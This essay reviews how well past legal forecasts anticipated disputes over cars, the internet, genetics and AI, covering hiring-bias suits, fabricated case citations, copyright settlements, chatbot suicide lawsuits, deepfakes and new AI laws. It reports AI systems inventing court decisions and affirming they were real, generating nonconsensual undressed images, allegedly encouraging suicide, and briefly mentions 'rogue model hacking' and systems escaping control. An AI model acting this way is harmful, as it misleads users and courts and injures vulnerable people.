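In 2016 Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst explained in the *California Law Review* how hiring software could discriminate without anyone intending it. A program that learns from a company's past decisions will copy the prejudices in them. Removing race or age from the data may not help, because other details, such as an address or a graduation date, can reveal either. They also thought this kind of discrimination would be hard to address under existing law, since an employer could argue that the program predicted job performance well.

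Derek Mobley sued Workday, which supplies hiring software to many large employers, in February 2023. Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and been turned down every time, once less than an hour after applying. In July 2024 a federal judge in California held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 she let the age claim go ahead on behalf of other applicants over 40. She did not decide in either ruling whether the software discriminated. Workday had told the court that employers using its software rejected 1.1 billion applications during the period at issue, so the group could be very large.

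Mobley's complaint closely matches the warning, except that he sued the supplier rather than the employers. In an earlier case, the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 in 2023 after the EEOC alleged that its software automatically rejected women over 55 and men over 60, a simple rule that requires no machine learning.

New York City acted on the warnings before any of these cases had ended. Since July 2023 it has required employers that use such software to publish a yearly audit for bias. Researchers checked 391 employers a few months later and found audits from only 18. Employers could decide for themselves whether their software was covered, so the law produced little evidence of how common the problem was.

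### A draft law without chatbots

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, such as government scoring of citizens' behaviour, and placed detailed duties on "high-risk" ones, including hiring, lending and policing. It also required chatbots to tell people they were machines, and generally required anyone who published a deepfake, a realistic fake image or recording, to label it.

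The draft had no rules for general-purpose models, so a company that built one had few duties until someone used it for a purpose on the list. ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the draft, while legislators were still debating the text.

The table grades these forecasts on the five questions. Solum is not in it, because he asked what the law should do if a program could act as a trustee but did not predict that one would.

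| Forecast | What harm? | Who sues whom? | Which rule? | When? | How often? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barocas and Selbst, 2016: biased hiring software | Probably right | Half right | Too early | None given | Unknown |
| European Parliament, 2017: robots as electronic persons | Half right | Wrong so far | Not due | None given | None given |
| Abraham and Rabin, 2019: manufacturers pay for all injuries | Right | Half right | Not due | Not due | Not due |
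| Johnson, 2021: no flood of injury suits | Right | Right | Right so far | None given | Right so far |
| European Commission, 2021: rules for each use of AI | Half right | Not due | Half right | None given | Unknown |

People who worked on language models came closer to predicting the disputes of the next few years. In December 2021 Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, listed 21 risks, including false information that causes harm in law or medicine, users who trust a humanlike program too much, and damage to the livelihoods of writers and artists. The list contains little about lawsuits, so a legislator would still have had to work out who would sue whom.

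### Invented court cases

In Roberto Mata's injury suit against the airline Avianca, his lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that did not exist. One lawyer had used ChatGPT for research, and when he asked it whether a case was real, it answered yes. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, quotes his remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" Federal rules already required lawyers to check the law they cite, so Castel did not need a new rule.

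The case was so embarrassing that the programmer Simon Willison hoped the publicity would "inoculate" other lawyers. Two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), he called that assumption naive. Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, keeps a database of AI hallucinations in legal filings. It listed 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the total had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026. Hicks adds that most involve people without a lawyer, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

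The number of cases now seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the first part of the fourth. At that pace the fourth quarter would end with about 200, though Charlotin may still find older decisions to add. He attributes most of the decline to better AI models, and he doesn't think there were ever very many cases. His database counts only cases in which a court dealt with invented material. As Charlotin points out in *AI Hallucination Cases*, the number of fake citations in court filings must be larger.

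Other mistakes are harder for a judge to notice. In research that Hicks describes, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that a client did not need to give up, or relied on real decisions that a later court had set aside. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which specialised legal research tools made errors 17 to 33% of the time. It also mentions a new state court rule that requires filers to verify that their authorities exist and are "accurately cited".

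Legal forecasters missed this problem. They had written very little about lawyers failing to check a machine's work, though they had written a good deal about machines replacing lawyers. Weidinger and her colleagues had at least identified the harm.

### Copyright and the pirate libraries

Developers train language models on huge collections of text, much of it under copyright. Benjamin Sobel, then at Harvard, warned in 2017 that such training might not be fair use if the model could write things that competed with the originals. He correctly identified both the harm and the legal rule five years before ChatGPT was released. Authors, newspapers, artists and record labels have since sued most of the large AI companies.

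The biggest payment so far came from a slightly different claim. In 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other writers sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on copyrighted books was lawful, but that Anthropic had wrongly taken millions of books from pirate websites. The law allows up to $150,000 for each deliberately infringed work, so the about 482,000 books in the case could in theory have cost Anthropic $72 billion. It settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. The Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that a judge approved the deal in July 2026 and that authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the books.

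Anthropic therefore paid for copying files without permission, which is roughly what Napster's users had done. Sobel's question about training remains unsettled. Two days after Alsup's ruling, another judge in the same court ruled for Meta in a similar case because the authors suing it had presented weak evidence. But the judge thought training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances, since a model could flood the market with competing books.

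### Suicide, deepfakes and libel

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed, declining at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech and allowing claims that the app was a defective product. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI, saying that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility. It is hard for a court to decide how far a chatbot contributed to a death, particularly when the person was already ill.

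Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, was alarmed at how quickly people confided in it. The basic danger was therefore already known, but neither the Parliament's resolution nor the draft AI Act dealt with it properly. The draft required chatbots to tell users that they were machines, but Setzer's app already carried a notice that its characters were invented. A 2025 California law requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide and lets injured users sue.

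Legal writers did better on deepfakes. Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron described sexual deepfakes in a 2019 article that also covered elections and national security. That year the company Deeptrace found that 96% of deepfake videos online were pornography made without consent, but politicians and journalists paid more attention to elections. The worst incident so far came around the start of 2026, when users of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had it undress women and some children in photographs on the social network X. One of the women, Ashley St. Clair, sued xAI that January. The labels that the 2021 draft required would have done little for her, because such pictures do harm even when viewers know they are fake.

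Programs that invent facts have led to fewer defamation cases than one might expect. In 2023 ChatGPT generated a false statement for a journalist that Mark Walters, a Georgia radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI, and a state judge ruled for the company in May 2025. The journalist had not believed the statement, ChatGPT had shown him a warning that it could be wrong, and Walters had lost nothing. Someone whose employer or bank believed such a statement would have a stronger case. Section 230 probably would not protect the company, because it covers only content that someone else provided.

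### How the laws made in advance have fared

The European Parliament and the member states added rules for general-purpose models to the AI Act before they adopted it in 2024. Since August 2025, companies that make these models have had to document them, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Makers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission could not fine companies until August 2026, so it is too early to say whether these rules work.

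The parts the Commission planned from the start are taking effect more slowly. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. Technical standards were late and companies complained about the cost, so the EU postponed the duties to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The same amendments banned systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, after the Grok episode showed the need for a ban.

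The Commission had also proposed a directive in 2022 to help victims of AI prove their cases, such as by letting courts presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Europe has instead updated its existing law on defective products to include software. The updated law applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 and may cover most of what the Parliament wanted for robots in 2017.

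Colorado passed the first broad American law on AI discrimination in May 2024, covering decisions about jobs, loans and housing. The legislature postponed its effective date from February to June 2026, then replaced it with a narrower version due to take effect in January 2027. The federal government also put pressure on the states. Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* describes a December 2025 order directing the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws, and predicts that Colorado's and California's will be the main targets. An executive order cannot displace a state statute by itself, so companies still had to prepare for the state laws.

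Three states have passed laws about the largest models, usually called frontier models. California's has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, protects employees who report dangers, and gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's law also takes effect then, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first to require independent yearly audits, starting in 2028. The main provisions are too new to judge, but these laws require less foresight than Colorado's because they mostly make companies disclose what they are doing and what has gone wrong.

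### Licensing by another route

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at hacking. President Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine such models before release. An article in Lawfare reports that the first draft gave the government 90 days, which the final version shortened, and that some people feared voluntary review would turn into licensing. The order addressed this fear by stating that nothing in the relevant section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

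Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export controls normally stop sensitive goods and technology from reaching other countries. This directive, quoted in Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, covered "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including those on Anthropic's own staff. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, in Foreign Policy In Focus, explains that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the government was worried about a way to bypass the safeguards on Fable's hacking abilities, a problem Anthropic called narrow.

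Anthropic restored access to Fable on 1 July after agreeing to more safeguards (Bove 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). By then OpenAI had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, cites a report that the administration cleared a wider launch on 8 July. Conner accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that the government acted in secret and without clear authority from Congress. In October, he noted in a Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), that the administration had still not published the voluntary framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

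Some people had foreseen this. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) is by a writer who argued when Trump signed the order that it really created a compulsory approval system, and who wrote on 26 June that events had proved him right. He was right about the result, but the government used a different legal power from the one he was discussing. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, which appeared before the export controls, may have been closer on the method, since it described the administration's way of regulating as one of "broad executive discretion".

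Lawyers also knew that export controls could reach AI models. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published rules on exporting the most advanced ones, and Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* advised companies to prepare, saying much of the plan would probably survive. The Trump administration dropped the rules that May. Hardly anyone seems to have expected the government to use the same kind of power to take an American product away from American customers. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Egan 2026), by a former State Department legal adviser, treats the controls as unprecedented.

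### Catastrophic harm

The most serious AI forecasts are about disasters, such as an attack with a new biological weapon that AI helped to design, or a system that escapes its developers' control. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers, along with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. It gave no date or probability. No such disaster has happened in the three years since, but that does not show the forecast was wrong, because it had no deadline.

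Sceptics can fairly reply that such a forecast can never be proved wrong. It can still be tested in part by checking whether the steps that would have to come before a disaster have happened. One of those steps has, since models are now capable of serious hacking. The Center for American Progress also mentions several recently disclosed incidents of "rogue model hacking". These developments are evidence that part of the forecast was right, but they do not show that a catastrophe is likely.

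Waiting for the first cases worked tolerably well for cars, although many people died before the law improved. There were thousands of accidents a year, most of them small, and each gave a court or legislature a chance to correct a bad rule. An AI catastrophe might happen without smaller accidents to learn from first. The company responsible could also owe far more than it owned, so a lawsuit would not fully compensate the victims, and the threat of one would not make the company careful enough beforehand. California's law counts an event as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Anthropic has already agreed to pay more than $1 billion in a dispute over books, but the worst disasters that people fear would cost thousands of times as much.

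Acting early also has drawbacks. Rules may target the wrong kind of machine, as they did in 2017, and in June 2026 a security measure against foreigners cut off every user for more than two weeks. Reports of smaller failures may be the best available substitute for first cases, if companies are honest about them. Starting in 2027, California's emergency services office must publish an annual summary of the incidents reported to it.

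## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table shows grades for eighteen forecasts on the five questions. "None given" means the forecaster did not commit to an answer. "Unknown" means the grade cannot be determined from the evidence, sometimes because a new law changed what happened.

| Forecast | What harm? | Who sues whom? | Which rule? | When? | How often? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
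| Huddy, 1909: defective cars | Right | Right | Half right | None given | None given |
| Huddy, 1909: owners who lend their cars | Right | Half right | Half right | None given | None given |
| Lawyers before 1930: trespass by overflight | Wrong | Half right | Wrong | None given | Wrong |
| Drafters of the uniform air law, 1922: low flights | Right | Half right | Half right | None given | None given |
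| Exon, 1995: children and online pornography | Right | Half right | Half right | Too early | None given |
| Cox and Wyden, 1995: services will stop moderating | Unknown | Right | Unknown | None given | Unknown |
| White Paper, 1995: mass copying | Right | Right | Half right | None given | Right |
| Johnson and Post, 1996: conflicts over borders | Right | Right | Half right | None given | None given |
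| Goldsmith, 1998: states will reach foreign websites | Right | Right | Right | None given | Half right |
| Hatch and others, 1999: year 2000 lawsuits | Half right | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Advisers on genetics, 1990 to 1994: discrimination | Half right | Half right | Half right | None given | Wrong before 2008, then unknown |
| National Research Council, 1992: police and relatives' DNA | Right | Half right | None given | None given | None given |
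| ACLU and Calo, 2011: drone surveillance | Unknown | Half right | Half right | None given | Unknown |
| Barocas and Selbst, 2016: biased hiring software | Probably right | Half right | Too early | None given | Unknown |
| European Parliament, 2017: robots as electronic persons | Half right | Wrong so far | Not due | None given | None given |
| Abraham and Rabin, 2019: manufacturers pay for all injuries | Right | Half right | Not due | Not due | Not due |
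| Johnson, 2021: no flood of injury suits | Right | Right | Right so far | None given | Right so far |
| European Commission, 2021: rules for each use of AI | Half right | Not due | Half right | None given | Unknown |

Several of these grades could reasonably go the other way. Supporters of Section 230 would grade Cox and Wyden "right", because a court had already penalised Prodigy for moderating. Overflight is graded "wrong" on the assumption that landowners' tolerance did more than the new statutes to prevent lawsuits. Exon would have scored badly on the legal rule at any time between 1997 and 2025. The genetics advisers would get a better grade if they got credit for what happened in life insurance.

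Forecasts in the harm column are also easier to get right than those in the other columns, because "copying" and "discrimination" each cover more possible outcomes than a date or a number does. And the table makes the forecasters look better than they were, since a list of forecasts omits the disputes they missed, such as those over car searches, sex trafficking on Backpage and invented court cases.

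### Four patterns

Forecasters predicted the kind of harm much more accurately than its timing or volume. Eleven of the eighteen were right or probably right about the harm, and only one was plainly wrong. Fifteen gave no date. Only the White Paper and Johnson were right about volume, and Johnson's forecast could still prove wrong. Both could extrapolate from existing evidence, because people were already copying pictures on bulletin boards in 1993 and road tests of driverless cars had produced few claims. John Eubank also had evidence to work from when he correctly predicted in 1930 roughly when people near airfields would start to object. Hatch had no such evidence and multiplied one guess by another.

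Many forecasters extrapolated from the first harm they could see. Lawyers wrote detailed rules about frightened horses, argued about planes crossing farms, and asked whether an online service was more like a newspaper or a news-stand. Huddy's account of a broken steering gear is the best counter-example. He had no decided case to extrapolate from, so he started from how the machine could fail and asked who would be to blame. The DeepMind researchers who listed the risks of language models in 2021 used much the same method and also did well.

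Forecasters tended to miss what happened once millions of people used a technology, companies found new ways to earn money from it, or governments adopted it. Huddy did not foresee that uninsured drivers would leave so many victims unpaid. Nobody in the 1995 House debate pictured a company that made its money from advertising and chose what each user saw next. But the White Paper foresaw mass use, and the ACLU and the National Research Council thought carefully about police use. Even these three foresaw only part of what happened, and missed planning inspectors, import bans and DNA databases that hobbyists had filled.

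The fourth pattern is that people use statutes in ways the drafters did not foresee. Makers of garage door openers and toner cartridges used a ban aimed at film and music pirates. Two warehouse workers won a genetic privacy case that had nothing to do with their health. Unforeseen uses can be welcome. For example, a bankruptcy rule prompted by a toy shop's customer list helped protect 23andMe's customers.

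The Year 2000 statute is an exception, because it was mostly invoked by the defendants its sponsors wanted to help. The delivery robot laws described in *Future-Proofing Law* (Chander, 2017) are another, though it is easy to predict who will benefit first from a law when one company has asked for it. Starship Technologies, whose robots weighed about 40 pounds, lobbied for laws to let them use pavements, and five American states passed them in 2017. One Wisconsin legislator apparently set the limit at 80 pounds by doubling the weight of Starship's robot. One competitor's robot weighed more than that, and Virginia's 50-pound limit excluded another that weighed 70 pounds.

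### Three theories

Graham (2012) argues in *Of Frightened Horses and Autonomous Vehicles* that the first lawsuits over an invention may be unlike the later ones and yet produce rules that last surprisingly long. The horse cases were atypical, but their special rules about when to stop disappeared along with the horses. The rules that lasted were more general. *Lewis v. Amorous*, decided when Georgia had few cars, made victims prove negligence, and *Zeran* still protects platforms that work quite differently from AOL. So a court probably does more lasting damage by deciding an odd early case on broad grounds than on narrow ones. Not every first case is odd, though, and the grocery that filed the first year 2000 suit had much the same complaint as many later plaintiffs.

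Graham also warns about analogies that depend on similarities of form. *Guideline I* (2007), a blog post on law and technology, gives telegraph companies as an early example. When customers sued over garbled messages, courts in California and New York both thought the outcome depended on whether the company was a common carrier, like a firm that transports goods, but they reached opposite conclusions. The judges in the CompuServe and Prodigy cases had the same trouble with analogies to newspapers and news-stands.

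Graham also argues that claims may stay scarce for years because injured people and their lawyers do not know whether they can win. The rush of suits under Illinois's genetic privacy law, after 25 years with few suits, fits this explanation well. Authors, however, began suing AI companies within a year of ChatGPT's release. Copyright law already offered them large damages, so they had less reason to wait for someone else to sue first.

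Gregory Mandel's theory is about whether legal disputes can be foreseen, and its claim varies in strength across three texts. Mandel (2007), in *History Lessons for a General Theory of Law and Technology*, concludes that the types of dispute a new technology brings "can be unforeseeable". *Guideline III* (2007), a blog post apparently by Mandel, makes the stronger claim in its title that they "are Unforeseeable". The later handbook chapter *Legal Evolution in Response to Technological Change* calls them "often unforeseeable".

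Huddy foresaw the suits against manufacturers, so it is false that the legal problems of new technologies always go unforeseen. The claim that they sometimes do is almost impossible to refute, since a single surprise would confirm it. The claim that they often do is more useful, and the cases give it a good deal of support, though nobody has counted all the disputes that each technology produced. It is hard to distinguish disputes that nobody could have foreseen from those that nobody happened to look for. For example, a lawyer in 1909 could have asked what else a policeman might do after stopping a car.

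The main example in *Guideline III* illustrates a slightly different lesson of Mandel's, that old categories can fit a new technology badly. In the 1980s the US government decided to regulate genetically engineered products under existing statutes. Five agencies ended up sharing the work under a dozen statutes, with gaps, overlaps and inconsistent decisions. Officials could still have foreseen some of the overlap by reading the statutes side by side.

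Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian law professor, finds more regularity. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, sorts the legal problems that follow technological change into four kinds:

- People may want a special law to ban, limit or encourage the new activity.
- Lawyers may be unsure how an existing rule applies to it.
- An existing rule may cover too much or too little.
- An existing rule may have lost its purpose.

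All four kinds of legal problem appear in the history of cars and the internet. Massachusetts wanted compulsory car insurance, judges were unsure what kind of publisher Prodigy was, the ban on breaking digital locks covered too much, and the rules about horses lost their purpose. Barbed wire provides an older example of the last kind. Some western states had protected cattle owners by requiring farmers to build a proper fence before they could sue over trampled crops. Barbed wire made fencing cheap, so the statutes no longer kept the range open, and farmers got the outcome the legislature had denied them.

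Bennett Moses turns this classification into a method for predicting problems. The forecaster lists everything the technology newly allows people to do and asks whether the law should restrict any of it. The forecaster then lists the existing rules and their purposes, and checks whether each rule clearly applies to each new activity, whether its purpose would suggest the opposite answer, and whether it depends on a fact that is no longer true. Doing this thoroughly "might take a professional life-time", so in practice an experienced lawyer would pick the rules most likely to cause problems.

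The method works well for finding gaps in the law. Applied to genetic testing, for example, it reveals the gap in disability law that worried GINA's supporters. But it depends heavily on the first list. To foresee the garage door case, someone in 1995 would have had to write down that ordinary household devices would soon contain copyrighted software. The method also does not show how many people will sue, which the forecasters in the table were worst at predicting.

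In *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?*, Bennett Moses (2007) calls the legal problems created by new technology "relatively rare and quite specific". A Massachusetts judge had little difficulty treating a name typed at the end of an e-mail as a signature, because courts had long accepted one at the end of a telegram. The judge who fined the lawyers in the Avianca case did not need a new rule either.

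It may also be possible to predict which technologies will cause trouble between countries. *Anticipating the Storm* (Safrin 2015) compares genetically modified crops with the mobile phone, which developed over the same period. Unlike the phone, the crops led to trade bans, disputes at the World Trade Organization and obstacles to patents. Consumer drones looked more like phones than crops, yet the United States stopped approving new foreign models, which is a reason not to rely too much on such a comparison.

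### Which institutions did best

Scholars and treatise writers appear to have done best. They were right or probably right about the harm in seven of eight forecasts, counting Calo and the ACLU together as one member of this group. Official and expert bodies were right in three of five, and legislators in one of four. The lawyers who worried about overflight belong to none of these groups.

These samples are too small and too selective to support a ranking. If legislators had an even chance of naming the harm correctly, they would still get one or none out of four nearly a third of the time. Luck is less likely to explain seven out of eight, but selection could well explain it. Law professors publish many predictions and later writers mostly remember the ones that came true, whereas a senator's speech stays in the official record whether or not it was right.

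The groups were also answering different questions. A professor can describe a possible harm without giving numbers, but Hatch was asking colleagues to change the law and needed to show them that the problem was large. Genome researchers had money for surveys, which is why we know more about genetic discrimination than about most other feared harms. Yet their programme did not clearly do better than Huddy, who used reported cases and a stop-watch.

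The table has no row for courts because judges seldom need to predict anything. When they did, the results were mixed, as with Justice Black and Judge Madden on aircraft noise. Their main advantage is that they usually decide after the harm has happened, with the injured person in front of them, which helps later victims more than the first ones.

### Designing laws for disputes nobody has foreseen

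Legislators can't write rules for disputes they haven't imagined, but they can choose forms of law that fail less badly when such disputes arise.

The simplest approach is a broad duty, such as the duty to take reasonable care. It needs almost no forecast, and it was adequate for both a broken wheel in 1916 and Tesla's Autopilot a century later. It did much less for people injured by uninsured drivers, because a right to sue someone with no money is worth little. A duty can also be too broad to guide anyone. Bennett Moses imagines a law requiring everyone to act in a way that preserves human life, under which no car manufacturer would know what to change.

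Technology-neutral wording is meant to be more definite without naming a device. In Bennett Moses's example, a law that requires anti-lock brakes favours one invention, while a law that requires every car to stop within a certain distance on a wet road lets engineers choose how. But the second law would still forbid a future car that stopped slowly and bounced harmlessly off whatever it hit. A drafter can always make the law's goal more general, but each time this makes the law harder to apply.

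California's rules on testing driverless cars show how a definition can fail. Chander explains that the rules covered technology able to drive without a person actively controlling or monitoring it. Tesla argued that they did not apply to Autopilot, because it needed a driver to watch the road. The rules therefore apparently did not cover Autopilot, even when drivers trusted it too much. GINA's definition of a genetic test worked better. It applied regardless of the reason for testing, so it protected the warehouse workers.

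But general wording also makes a law's mistakes affect more cases. The ban on breaking digital locks could cover toner cartridges because Congress had not limited it to films and music. Chander suggests that legislators can leave some questions for judges to settle afterwards, as they do with fair use in copyright. That would have suited the toner dispute, though it leaves people uncertain about the law until someone pays for a lawsuit.

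A legislature can also set a general goal and let an agency write the details. Bennett Moses favours this because experts at an agency can usually revise a rule faster than a legislature can. It worked fairly well in 1926, when Congress left the minimum height for flights to the Secretary of Commerce. But agencies can be slow too, as when the FAA missed its deadline for drones. Part of Bennett Moses's argument relied on the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, so American agencies now have less room to adapt old statutes to new machines.

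Delegation does not protect people from the government itself. When the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, giving the department more discretion would not have helped the customers who lost access. Time limits on emergency orders and a duty to publish the reasons for them would probably have helped more.

Expiry dates force legislators to look at a law again. Virginia's two-year ban on most police drones expired in 2015, and the legislature replaced it with a warrant requirement after seeing how other states had handled them. An expiry date on Section 230 would have made Congress reconsider it once platforms began choosing what people saw. It would also have given the largest platforms a regular occasion to lobby, and small websites would have had to plan around a protection that might disappear.

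It matters which part of a law expires. In copyright law, the exceptions to the ban on breaking digital locks expire, but the ban does not. If the ban had instead lapsed for any product where nobody could show piracy, it would have ended the disputes over printers and garage doors much sooner. But for a protection that many people rely on, a compulsory review seems safer than automatic expiry.

Incident reporting is meant to show how often a harm occurs, which is the question forecasters answered worst. Better figures on accident victims who were never compensated might have led more states to require car insurance, and to do so earlier. Reports are much less useful when victims don't know what happened to them, as when an employer secretly rejects a job applicant over a genetic test. A reporting rule may also miss cases if companies decide for themselves whether it covers them, as they do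 under New York City's audit requirement for hiring software.

Even official figures can be misleading. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the federal road safety agency found that the crash rate of Tesla cars had fallen by 40% after they got automatic steering. Chander points out that the agency had counted cars with the software installed, whether or not anyone was using it, and that other safety features may have been added at the same time. The agency also declined to release the data. A reporting law should therefore specify what companies must count and let outsiders check it.

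### Waiting or acting early

Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that most new technologies should be left to the common law, the general rules that judges develop case by case. One reason is that legislators cannot know how a technology will develop, so they write rules before the legal questions are clear. Another is that large companies can shape new rules and afford to comply with them, while small companies may struggle to do either. For example, the small network Bluesky withdrew from Mississippi after a 2024 state law required social media sites to check users' ages. Agency rules also go out of date because they are so laborious to change.

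In Dickinson's example of the early passenger lift, judges were holding owners to the ordinary duty of care by 1905, but legislatures added rules of their own. Minnesota required licensed operators only in cities of more than 50,000 people, and New York barred women from operating lifts before seven in the morning.

The same history also contains evidence for the other side. Some of the special statutes required safety clutches and automatic doors, which seem sensible. In 1895 the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected a claim against a lift manufacturer under the privity rule, which Cardozo abandoned for cars in 1916. Courts later corrected the common law, but people hurt in the meantime got nothing from the manufacturer.

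General law has also been less constant than Dickinson suggests. Gifford (2018) argues in *Technological Triggers to Tort Revolutions* that locomotives and other powerful machines led American law to replace strict liability with negligence, and that later machines brought about workers' compensation. Legislatures had to create workers' compensation because the judges' rules had left many injured workers without a remedy.

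The argument for waiting is strongest while engineers are still deciding what to build. Gervais argues in *The Regulation of Inchoate Technologies* that regulation is more likely to fail the less settled the technology is. In *Commuting to Mars*, Calo objects to Abraham and Rabin's plan for driverless cars on similar grounds, writing that their proposal "is certain; the future is not". Johnson objected to a federal law on injury claims for a similar reason.

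Acting early makes more sense when nobody can undo the harm. A court can order a company to pay for a damaged car but cannot make stolen DNA records secret again. Chander adds that someone who buys unfinished software accepts the risk, whereas pedestrians and cyclists never agreed to help test Autopilot.

The other reason to act early is that people build businesses and habits around whatever the law allows, as Collingridge warned. Bennett Moses cites work by Gaia Bernstein suggesting that how a technology spreads can show when intervention is becoming urgent. But Bennett Moses also sees a danger in acting too soon, because legislatures are slow to correct themselves.

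Early laws also create entrenched interests. Starship benefited from the weight limits it had lobbied for, and platforms grew under a legal protection that Congress has found hard to narrow. A legislature that acts early should therefore make its first law easy to change. Colorado had relatively little to undo when it rewrote its AI law because the original had never taken effect.
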